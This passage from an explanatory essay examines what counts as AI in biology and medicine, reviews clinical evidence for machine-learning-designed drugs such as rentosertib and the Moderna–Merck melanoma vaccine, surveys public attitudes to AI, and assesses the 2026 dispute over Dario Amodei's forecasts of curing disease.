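Profile hidden Markov models are harder to classify. They learn their parameters from example proteins, which should make them AI, but biologists have used them routinely for thirty years, and the Commission treats long, routine use as a sign that a system is not AI. ET-Pfam, the group of neural networks described earlier, assigns proteins to the same families and would almost certainly qualify as AI. Both methods could therefore give a protein the same label, but only ET-Pfam would count as AI. MYCIN, which is older than both and learned nothing from data,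 would probably qualify too.

Whether a gene-expression classifier counts as AI under the Commission's guidance could depend on its algorithm. A random forest trained to recognize a tumour type resembles the Commission's examples of supervised learning. Logistic regression trained on the same patients for the same purpose might be excluded. However, the Commission's sentence about regression is badly worded, and a lawyer could argue that it covers only regression used to speed up other calculations. The weighted vote that Golub and colleagues used for leukaemia is simpler than logistic regression.

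Regulators have not always called such tests AI. When the FDA cleared MammaPrint in 2007, it called the test an "in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assay", meaning a laboratory test that combines several measurements into one score.

AlphaFold 2 is AI by both general definitions and is one of the best-known AI systems in science. It is missing from the FDA's list only because it is not a medical device, so the number of listed devices is a poor measure of how much AI biologists use.

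RFdiffusion is a generative model in the technical sense, but it is less clear whether it is generative AI in the public sense. Ronge and colleagues identify four features that matter in public discussion: the kinds of media a system handles, interaction, flexibility and productivity. RFdiffusion is productive, but it makes only protein backbones, and its users supply structures and settings instead of holding a conversation. An agent can add the missing features, so someone who asks Claude for a protein binder in plain English is using generative AI in both senses, even if a program like RFdiffusion creates the backbone.

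### A broad label or several narrow ones

The best argument for a broad label is that these methods can fail in the same ways. Overfitting and data leakage affect both a weighted sum of 50 genes and a network with billions of parameters, and testing on new data helps expose them. Poor performance outside the original studies is also not specific to any one technique. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that medical AI programs often do worse in varied clinical settings than in the studies that supported their approval.

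A broad definition is also harder to evade. If logistic regression is exempt and neural networks are not, a company can avoid the rules by choosing the older method, even though a wrong diagnosis does the same harm with either method. The Commission's exclusions are open to this objection. They keep the Act from covering every spreadsheet, but a threshold based on possible harm would do that more directly.

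The argument for narrower labels is that different systems need different evidence. For that reason, the FDA may assess generative devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want to go further and regulate them more like healthcare providers than like equipment.

Broad labels also encourage people to apply evidence about one system to another. Most of the more than 1,600 authorizations for AI in medicine are for radiology, and officially none is for generative AI, so they are not evidence that a chatbot's medical advice is reliable. A chatbot's invented references are also no reason to distrust a program that reads mammograms.

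The narrower labels are clearly better for evidence. For regulation, a system's use seems more important than either kind of label. The FDA could review UpDoc as a dose calculator, and require the software documentation appropriate to a product that can harm patients, without first deciding whether it was AI. But this approach can overlook risks that come from the technique. The FDA summary reports tests of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely, and lists clinical studies as "not applicable". It gives no figure for how often the conversational interface records a blood-sugar reading incorrectly.

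## Medicines developed with machine learning in clinical trials

Most devices on the FDA's AI list reached the market because they resembled an older device. The developer of a new medicine instead has to test it in people, usually in three rounds of trials, and most candidates fail.

### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, typically a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, and improve it until they have a candidate worth testing for safety in animals. In phase 1, doctors give the candidate to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and how the body handles it. Phase 2 gives the first real evidence of whether it helps patients, and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews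 the results.

| Stage | Typical length | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 3–5 years | 49% |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | 31% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 48% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 71% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 42% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 9% |

The length of the first stage comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. The other figures for the first two rows are estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The rest come from a study in which the trade group Biotechnology Innovation Organization and two partners analysed 9,704 development programmes between 2011 and 2020. They counted a candidate as a failure even if its owner dropped it for business reasons.

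The chances of success at each stage from phase 1 onwards multiply to 0.079 (0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906), so about one in 13 candidates that enter phase 1 becomes an approved medicine.

Drugs fail in clinical trials most often because they are not effective enough. Richard Harrison examined phase 2 and phase 3 failures from 2013 to 2015 for which companies had given a reason, and found that 52% were due to poor efficacy and 24% to poor safety. More candidates fail in phase 2 than in any other phase because it is often the first test of whether the target matters in patients. A company that chose the wrong target may not find out until then, years later.

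### How much time faster design saves

Suppose design takes four years, animal tests take one, and trials and review take 10.5, for a total of 15.5 years. Making design ten times faster would shorten the total to 11.9 years, a reduction of 23%, and eliminating design time entirely would shorten it by only 26%.

Trials are hard to speed up. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) points out that the process is slow partly on purpose, to ensure drugs are safe and effective. A trial that measures how many patients relapse within two years also takes at least two years.

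Designing a drug candidate faster does not by itself make it more likely to succeed. A company could use the time it saves to design more candidates, but it would still have to pay for trials of each one, and about 12 in 13 would still fail.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Untreated patients live for a median of two to three years, and the drugs that have been standard since 2014 slow the decline but don't stop it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company used machine learning to choose both the drug's target and the molecule.

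The company's PandaOmics software produced several ranked lists of genes and combined them. Some lists were based on gene activity and other measurements of patients' tissue, some on networks of interacting proteins, and some on the text of scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers restricted the search to kinases that a small molecule could act on and favoured those that nobody had tried as targets for the disease, and TNIK ranked first.

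Insilico had checked this software with what it calls a "time machine" test. It trained the models on data published before a certain date, then tested whether they predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. Splitting the data by date guards against one kind of leakage. But the test measures how well the software predicts which targets companies will pursue, not which will work in patients.

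TNIK was a new target for this disease, but earlier studies had already linked it to several of the processes behind scarring. An existing TNIK inhibitor had also blocked a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells.

A second program, Chemistry42, generated the molecules. The researchers gave it published structures of TNIK and chose the pocket where the protein normally holds ATP, the cell's fuel. They specified a point where the new molecule should form a hydrogen bond, and asked for a water-repelling part to fill a cavity behind the pocket. They then picked molecules that looked practical to make and tested them in the laboratory. The first ones bound TNIK tightly but would have made poor drugs, because they dissolved badly, broke down quickly in liver extracts, and blocked enzymes that the body uses to process other medicines. A further round of optimization produced rentosertib. Getting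 from target to candidate took about 18 months. Compared with the four years assumed above, that saves 2.5 years, or 16% of the total.

The target search mostly used older bioinformatics methods, such as comparing gene activity in diseased and healthy tissue, which dates back to the microarray studies of the 1990s. However, PandaOmics also includes transformer models of the kind behind chatbots. Ren and colleagues call the target search "predictive"; the generative part was Chemistry42's design of new molecules.

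After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, while the patients continued their usual treatment. Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

The trial mainly tested safety. Adverse events, meaning any medical problems during the trial, occurred in 83% of patients on the highest dose and 71% of those on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the adverse events that most often led patients to stop treatment. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so a few dropouts can noticeably change an average.

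Attention focused on a secondary result, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

| Group | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 |

The difference between the groups is 118.7 mL, with a rough confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 250 mL if the groups are treated as independent. *TechBio 3.0* notes that the gain of 98.4 mL exceeds the roughly 80 mL that counts as meaningful to patients, but the data are compatible with a much smaller effect. An average improvement is still encouraging in a disease where patients normally get worse, though twelve weeks is too short to show whether the improvement lasts or helps people live longer.

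On 7 July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a phase 3 trial. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, the company decided to skip phase 2b in China. Phase 2b is a larger trial that usually helps settle the dose. Skipping it saves more time than many improvements in design could, but it also means the evidence for a benefit to the lungs comes largely from the 18 patients on the highest dose.

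A successful phase 3 trial would show that rentosertib works, but not how much the software contributed, because the trial compares the drug with a placebo and doesn't compare methods of finding drugs. Nobody knows whether experienced chemists with the same structures of TNIK would have found something as good, or how long it would have taken them. Success would also not prove that TNIK was the right target. In laboratory tests, rentosertib blocked several other kinases involved in scarring, though only at higher concentrations, and some of its effect could come from blocking them.

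### The Moderna and Merck cancer vaccine

Intismeran autogene is a vaccine that Moderna and Merck make separately for each patient, after surgeons have removed the tumour. It is meant to train the immune system to attack any cancer cells left behind.

Molecules called HLA hold short fragments of a cell's own proteins on its surface. Immune cells called T cells inspect these fragments and can kill a cell that displays an unfamiliar one. A mutation in a tumour can produce such a fragment, known as a neoantigen. But HLA molecules differ from person to person and hold only some fragments, so most mutations never become visible to T cells.

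Choosing the mutations for a vaccine takes several steps:

1. A laboratory sequences DNA from the tumour and from healthy blood cells, and software lists the mutations found only in the tumour.
2. Software works out which HLA molecules the patient has.
3. A predictive model estimates which mutated fragments those molecules will display. RNA data can show whether the tumour uses the gene at all.
4. The program ranks the mutations, and the manufacturer encodes the best ones in a single strand of messenger RNA (mRNA).

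In an invented example, one fragment has a 50% chance of being displayed and, if displayed, a 20% chance of provoking T cells, so its overall chance is 10%. Another fragment looks more foreign to T cells, with a 40% chance of provoking them if displayed, but has only a 5% chance of being displayed. Its overall chance is 2%, so it ranks lower. Moderna's *Exploring One Medicine for One Patient* says that the companies' own algorithm selects up to 34 mutations. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders do not know exactly how it weighs them.

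These predictions are often wrong. In a trial of a different personalized vaccine, for pancreatic cancer, only 25 of 230 chosen neoantigens (11%) produced a measurable T-cell response (cited in Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development*). Rates in other trials were much higher, but the vaccines and measurement methods varied.

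Including many mutations partly makes up for this inaccuracy. If each of 34 mutations had an independent 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 98%. But the successes are not independent. Half of the 16 patients in the pancreatic trial responded to none of their neoantigens, far more than chance would explain, so something about the patient or the tumour must also affect the response.

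Nearly all of this is older bioinformatics. The first step is a form of variant calling, which DeepVariant also does. The earliest programs for predicting HLA binding, in the 1990s, used tables of weights much like the intron table in the first section, and neural networks later replaced many of them. The algorithm selects from mutations that the tumour already contains, and nothing in the companies' public descriptions involves generative AI.

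An earlier trial randomly assigned 157 patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, to the vaccine plus the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab or to pembrolizumab alone. *Personalised neoantigen vaccines for precision oncology in Southeast Asia* reports that the vaccine group did better, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the phase 3 trial, INTerpath-001, all 1,137 patients received pembrolizumab. The trial was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who also received the vaccine and who received a placebo.

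On 19 August 2026 the companies announced that the trial had met its main goal at a planned interim analysis, but gave no figures, according to Consultant360's *Intismeran Autogene mRNA Therapy Plus Pembrolizumab Meets Phase 3 Endpoints*. The figures followed on 22 October. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, gives these results after a median of about two years:

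| Result | Vaccine and pembrolizumab | Placebo and pembrolizumab |
|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| Alive without distant spread at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Severe side effects of treatment | 14.2% | 13.4% |

The first row means that the vaccine prevented a recurrence or death within two years for about one in every eight patients who received it. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recurrence or death in the two groups over the whole period, was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.75. Even a ratio of 0.75 would be a substantial benefit. Fever and pain at the injection site each affected about half of the vaccinated patients.

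In the first six months, while patients were still receiving their doses, the vaccine made no difference (a hazard ratio of 0.99). After that, the ratio was 0.42. A delay makes sense for a treatment that has to build up an immune response, and the researchers had planned this analysis in advance. But the later figure leaves out everyone who relapsed early, so the overall ratio of 0.58 better summarizes what a patient can expect at the start.

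It is too early to tell whether the vaccine helps people live longer, though the companies report a favourable trend. Some analysts questioned its value because giving immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well and cost less. The trial did not test that alternative.

INTerpath-001 provides much stronger evidence for a medicine than anything yet published on rentosertib, but no stronger evidence for the algorithm, because it compared the whole vaccine with a placebo. To measure the algorithm's contribution, researchers would need a third group whose vaccines contained mutations picked at random, or by a simple rule, from each patient's tumour. If that group did just as well, the benefit would come from the mRNA technology and the number of mutations rather than from the algorithm's ranking. Merck reports that some patients in the earlier trial developed new T cells linked to the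 neoantigens in their vaccines. At least some of the algorithm's choices therefore seem to have worked, though a cruder ranking might have included the same ones.

### Success rates by phase

In *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Dubach credits Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) with the first systematic analysis of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials. They counted the molecules that had completed each phase by the end of 2023.

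| Phase | AI-discovered molecules that succeeded | Rate | Industry, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 29% |

The phase 1 success rate is probably higher than the industry figure for reasons other than chance, even though the sample is small and the confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%. Software may be good at avoiding molecules that are toxic or that the body handles badly. But a young company with one or two drugs has a strong incentive to continue, while a large one may drop a safe candidate for business reasons, which the industry figure counts as a failure.

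The phase 2 success rate is too uncertain to show much. Its confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%, and one fewer success would have lowered the rate to 30%, almost the same as the industry's. None of these figures covers phase 3.

Some later results have been disappointing. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, reported in 2024 that its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain was safe, but according to Fortune there was little evidence that it worked. The company dropped the drug in 2025.

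Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* states that no AI-discovered drug has completed clinical trials and reached patients. Whether that is true depends on whether "discovered" includes finding a new use for an existing drug. In early 2020, the company BenevolentAI searched a database of biological relationships for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In a British trial with 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, against 14% of the others. The FDA approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. Chemists had invented the molecule years earlier, and doctors might have tried it for COVID-19 anyway because it calms the immune system.

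*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a Perspective published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026, helps explain the limited effect on patients so far. It distinguishes finding a ligand, a molecule that attaches to a target, from finding a drug, which has to meet many more conditions. The first TNIK inhibitors from Chemistry42 attached well to their target but were bad drugs. The binders from the Claude study are only ligands so far.

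### Better targets could reduce failures

The calculation of time saved assumes that machine learning only speeds up design. If it also helped companies choose better targets, fewer drugs would fail in phase 2, and the gain could be much larger.

If the phase 2 success rate doubled from 28.9% to 57.8% and nothing else changed, the chance of approval for a candidate entering phase 1 would rise from 7.9% to 15.7%. The industry would need about three phase 2 trials for each approved medicine instead of nearly seven. Patients would also spend less time in trials of drugs that cannot help them.

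There is good evidence that the choice of target matters this much. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetics linked their target to the disease. The genetic evidence comes mostly from comparing the DNA of many people with and without a disease, using statistics rather than generative AI. Models such as AlphaGenome might add to this evidence by suggesting which gene a variant affects, which is often the hardest part to work out.

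It is less clear that today's companies are working on the right problem. According to an industry article in European Biotechnology, much of the attention goes to improving molecules rather than understanding disease, and better molecules alone are unlikely to do much for results in patients. Software that ranks targets partly by what scientists write about could also favour popular ideas over correct ones. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will test one target chosen this way. Researchers will need results from dozens of such targets to find out whether they fail less often than others.

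## What the public takes AI to mean and what it expects of science

A newspaper may call rentosertib an AI drug and ChatGPT an AI chatbot on the same page without explaining how the software behind them differs. Some researchers and journalists argue that using the same word for both distorts what people expect of science. Pollsters have mostly asked about "AI" in general, but when they describe a particular use, people answer quite differently.

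### What people recognize as AI

In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults six multiple-choice questions about which feature of an everyday product used AI. The most people, 68%, recognized a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep, and 65% recognized a customer-service chatbot. Only 51% picked the email feature that filters out spam, one of the oldest common uses of machine learning. Three in ten people got all six right.

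In late 2024, Gallup asked about 4,000 adults which of six kinds of product that contain AI, such as navigation apps and streaming services, they had used in the past week. Nearly all of them had used at least one, but about two in three did not realize that they had used AI.

Many people therefore have a narrower idea of AI than specialists do, but these surveys do not establish that they equate AI with chatbots. In Pew's quiz, slightly more people recognized AI in the fitness tracker than in the chatbot, and neither survey covered scientific software.

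### Medicine compared with AI in general

Since 2021 Pew has also asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% by the summer of 2023 and 50% in June 2025. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, gives the 52% figure as a reason for language researchers to speak more carefully to journalists.

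Almost all of the rise came in the first eight months after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots probably changed how people feel about everything called AI. But news about jobs and dangers increased at the same time, and Pew did not ask people what they had in mind when they answered.

The table sets that general question beside others from Pew's surveys.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
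| June 2025, 5,023 adults | AI in daily life | 10% more excited, 50% more concerned |
| June 2025, 5,023 adults | AI in developing new medicines | 66% want it to play at least a small role |
| August 2024, 5,410 adults | AI's effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% expect it to be positive |
| August 2024, 5,410 adults | AI's effect on medical care over 20 years | 44% expect it to be positive |
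| December 2022, 11,004 adults | AI in their own skin cancer screening | 65% would want it |
| December 2022, 11,004 adults | A chatbot for their own mental health support | 79% would not want it |

The two questions from August 2024 are the easiest to compare because they have the same form and the same respondents. People were more than twice as likely to expect AI to have good effects in medicine as in the country as a whole. Pew also asked 1,013 AI experts the medical question, and 84% expected a positive effect, so even about medicine the public is far less hopeful than the experts.

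People also have doubts about some medical uses of AI, however. In the 2022 survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. The same people mostly welcomed a program that checks skin for cancer and rejected a chatbot as a counsellor. They may not have known how either one works, but they judged the two differently based on a description of the task, which counts against the idea that the public lumps all AI together.

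The label alone can still affect people's judgement. In two experiments published in 2022, with 397 and 622 people, Markus Langer and colleagues described decision-making software to some participants as "artificial intelligence" and to others with terms such as "an algorithm" or "a computer program". The choice of term changed how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. Langer's group did not test scientific software, but the same experimental design would work for a structure predictor.

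### How the press uses the word

Igor Ryazanov and colleagues analysed 5,846 English-language news articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Coverage rose tenfold after the release. Journalists also linked AI more closely with danger, and the human-like qualities they gave it changed.

In *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, Kaiser charts how often US media used the terms "AI", "generative AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) between November 2020 and November 2023. AGI is a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at most tasks. Journalists usually wrote just "AI". Kaiser argues that readers interpret the term using what they have seen in films, and so imagine something close to AGI when the story is about a chatbot. Kaiser's evidence is that only 18% of Americans had used a system like ChatGPT, while more than half were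 worried about AI. But people can reasonably worry about a technology they have not used, and counting words in articles does not show what readers picture.

Kaiser proposes that journalists write either "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence". Neither term fits AlphaFold 2 or a program that reads mammograms, so a journalist who followed this advice would still have no name for most of the methods biologists use.

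Companies did much to shape news coverage of AI even before chatbots. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford University examined 760 articles about AI from British news outlets in 2018 and found that nearly 60% centred on industry products and announcements. Coyne (2026) argues in *Cutting Through the AI Hype* that technology companies use "AI" as a marketing term because it has no fixed definition.

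### Credit and blame

People might credit chatbots with AlphaFold's achievements because both are called AI. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* shows how this could happen. The article opens with a forecast from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then turns to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who cites AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures as a sign of what AI can do for research. Shrivastav warns that those structures do not prove that cures are coming, but never mentions that AlphaFold and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, are different kinds of system. A reader could easily take AlphaFold's record as support for a forecast about Claude. This is only one article, though, and nobody seems to have measured how many readers make the mistake.

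The public might also blame scientific software for problems caused by chatbots. In a September 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about four in ten US adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The question did not distinguish between kinds of AI. Training AlphaFold 2 took roughly 1/900 of the processor-hours needed to train a large language model, so a person worried about data centres has little reason to object to protein structure prediction. It is unknown whether people do object to it, though Pew's figures on medicines suggest that most do not.

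There is clearer evidence of blame spreading from another source. Coyne lists discriminatory or mistaken results from software used in hiring, lending, criminal justice and child welfare, and generalizes from them to machine learning. Most of those tools are predictive models that score people. Their failures are a good reason for a public agency to be careful about buying one, which is Coyne's purpose, but they are weak evidence about software that finds genes.

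### Laboratory results read as cures

People mistake early results for treatments, and they did so long before ChatGPT. Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases on health research that British universities issued in 2011. Of the releases about animal studies, 36% exaggerated what the results meant for humans. Among news stories based on those exaggerated releases, 86% also exaggerated, compared with 10% of stories based on accurate releases. The gap is large, but the study cannot prove that the releases caused the news stories to exaggerate.

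In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) describes a similar problem in research grants. Scientists promise breakthroughs to win funding, and afterwards the scientist, the university and the funding agency all benefit from declaring the project a success. Some of this account is based on Sobkowicz's own conversations with agencies, which either reported no failed projects or would not provide figures.

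Anthropic claimed more in the binder publicity discussed earlier than in its paper. That fits this older pattern of exaggeration, as does the excitement over Duke's chemotherapy tests. Calling a result "AI" may make the exaggeration worse, but the people who write the announcements have the same incentives whatever the method.

### Money and attention

Siegel argues in *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies* that excitement about all-powerful AI harms ordinary machine-learning projects by inflating expectations and distracting managers from the modest improvements those projects can make. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had similarly warned that sellers' promises may make real progress look insignificant by comparison (quoted in *Melanie Mitchell on AI hype*).

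Wilson writes that James Lighthill reported to the British government in 1973 that AI had nowhere produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and that funding then fell. Wilson also cites the computer scientist James Hendler, who believes AI researchers later "disowned" expert systems, which were working well in industry, in favour of topics where they had made less progress. If expectations of chatbots collapsed, funders might likewise turn away from other useful methods that are also called AI.

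So far, the enthusiasm for chatbots does not seem to have drawn money away from other uses of machine learning in biology and medicine. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of AlphaFold, raised $600 million in 2025, at the height of that enthusiasm. The FDA authorized more AI devices that year than in any year before, and officially none of them used generative AI. Neither fact rules out some diversion. A biologist may well find it harder to get a grant for maintaining a sequence database than for building a language model. But demonstrating a loss would require evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to older methods, and most investors in chatbot companies would not have funded hidden Markov models.

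### Margaret Mitchell's argument

Margaret Mitchell, an AI scientist who studies the ethics of the technology, made the best-known recent statement of the whole complaint in *Generative AI hype distracts us from AI's more important breakthroughs*, which MIT Technology Review published in December 2025 as part of a series on inflated expectations. She is a different person from Melanie Mitchell, whose warning appears above.

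Mitchell begins with a Paul McCartney concert in April 2022. Engineers had used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice and image from a 1969 recording, and McCartney sang along with the result. To make this possible, researchers had spent years teaching machines to see and hear. ChatGPT came out later the same year, and its ability to converse captured the public's imagination. Mitchell considers this a "seductive distraction" from the kinds of AI most likely to improve or save lives.

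The MASAI trial supports this view well because it tested a predictive model in ordinary mammography screening, whereas the language-model system MAI-DxO was scored on simulated cases. Anyone judging medical AI by the quality of its evidence would have given the mammography model more attention.

One objection is that predictive models also have a poor record. According to The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who counted papers with data leakage, convincingly document that predictive AI cannot do what its sellers promise. They are mainly concerned with programs that forecast people's futures, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reading a mammogram is different because the tumour is already in the image. The objection therefore does not undermine the mammography results, but it does mean that a model is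 not necessarily good because it is predictive.

A second difficulty is that the two kinds of AI share much of their technology. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how researchers had traditionally used neural networks to recognize patterns, but began using them to generate patterns after a 2014 paper on what became known as generative adversarial networks. In biology, RFdiffusion began as a structure predictor, and AlphaFold 3 predicts with a diffusion model. Even the Lennon example is hard to classify, because the software produced sound, as generative AI can, but it was estimating a voice that was already on the tape.

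The most serious objection, a more recent one, is that general language models now do some of the work that Mitchell wants people to notice. In the Claude binder study, a language model ran the specialized programs and chose which proteins to test. If such agents become a normal way to do research, interest in chatbots is partly interest in science. Mitchell could reply that the specialized programs made the designs and supplied the scores, and that nobody has shown the agent did better than a script. For now that reply is fair for protein design, but it is weaker for diagnosis, where the language model does the reasoning itself.

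### The 2026 dispute over curing cancer

On 15 August 2026, Amodei posted a long message on X about the public's distrust of AI. Willison (2026) reproduces the main passage. Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer was "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people found it deceptive. He added, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He also accepted that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology and committed to avoiding empty promises until there were real results.

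An OpenAI employee disagreed that cures would bring trust, pointing out that drug companies constantly produce advances and are still among the least trusted businesses (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Anthropic began selling its shares to investors with a video in which Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in the accompanying letter, and did not include mental illness in their list of diseases. They wrote that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, according to Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026).

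The August post had criticized this kind of talk as ineffective, not false, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. They are still hard to reconcile, because Amodei had told the public that such promises sounded deceptive and then made one to people deciding whether to buy shares.

The forecast was not new. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), traces it through an interview with the American programme *60 Minutes* and an essay in September 2026. CNN (2025) had called talk of a disease-free future one of the industry's favourite unfalsifiable claims, but the November version is falsifiable because it sets a deadline of 2036.

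Amodei's fullest account is an essay from October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*. It predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into five to ten years, but the period starts only once "powerful AI" exists. Its goals also vary by disease, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* points out:

| Disease | Goal in the 2024 essay |
|---|---|
| Cancer | Eliminate most forms, though rare or difficult ones might persist |
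| Alzheimer's disease | Mainly prevention, since existing damage may be hard to undo |
| Heart disease | Better treatments |
| Mental illness | Cure or prevent most conditions |

The video left out these qualifications and changed the timing. For the forecast to come true, powerful AI would have to exist already if the work takes ten years, but could arrive as late as 2031 if it takes five.

### The case for fast cures

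One of Amodei's reasons for optimism is that a few insights drive most progress in biology, and researchers often reach them by luck. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing method he traces to a scientist who happened to hear a lecture on bacterial immune systems. He says someone could have made the connection thirty years earlier. A system that had read everything might find many such connections.

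The history of CRISPR supports only part of this. Biologists first noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but did not show by experiment that they belonged to a bacterial immune system until 2007. Researchers turned it into an editing tool in 2012, so most of the delay was in finding out what the sequences did, not in connecting two known facts. Regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine eleven years later, in late 2023.

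AI might also speed up the experiments themselves. The 2024 essay describes systems that help choose experiments and improve experimental methods, as well as analyse the data. This seems less speculative now than it did in 2024, before the Claude binder study. The founders' letter also describes work with drug companies on everything from discovery to trials, and gives the example that Claude can cut the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". That saves real time, but patients must still be treated and followed before the report can be written.

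According to the essay, clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs have small or unclear effects, which take many patients and a lot of time to detect. Researchers could show sooner that a very effective drug works. The COVID-19 vaccines, for example, went from design to authorization in under a year.

Amodei also has a personal reason for urgency. *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei spoke of a treatment that had come too late for his father. This explains why Amodei thinks speed matters, but it is not evidence about how fast cures will come.

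Other technology executives have made similar forecasts. Shrivastav reports that Hassabis expects AI to cut drug discovery from a decade to weeks and has spoken of a possible "end of disease" within about ten years. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, made the much weaker claim that AI might help defeat cancer within the present generation's lifetime.

### Replies from doctors and drug companies

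Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness within ten years was impossible. The American cardiologist Eric Topol also said it was impossible, but added that he was very optimistic about AI's effect on health. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes Topol as a great admirer of Hassabis.

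Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, called the forecast "not likely" because biology is still "largely a blank page" and testing treatments on people in randomized trials takes longer than anything else. He expected steady, incremental progress from AI.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was blunter and called such projections "complete BS". According to Shrivastav, Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms on a task involving 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a viable drug. The result is hard to interpret without knowing when the tests took place, what methods the firms used, or how many viable drugs Vertex's own chemists would have found among the same compounds.

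In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) collects further replies. Rich Law estimated that data exist for less than 1% of biology, and expected AI to deliver a few better drugs slightly faster. Rod Wong, a doctor who described himself as a believer in AI, accepted that development would get much shorter but listed steps that nobody may skip, including animal experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-medicine company, thought a more realistic goal was to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV. Marcus is a long-standing critic of AI companies and chose replies that agreed with him, so the replies are not a fair sample of expert opinion.

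The point about time is strong. At the typical pace given in the previous section, a drug takes 10.5 years to get from phase 1 to approval. A drug that entered its first trial on the day of the video would reach patients in spring 2037, after the deadline. Most cures that arrive in time would therefore have to be in trials already or move much faster than usual.

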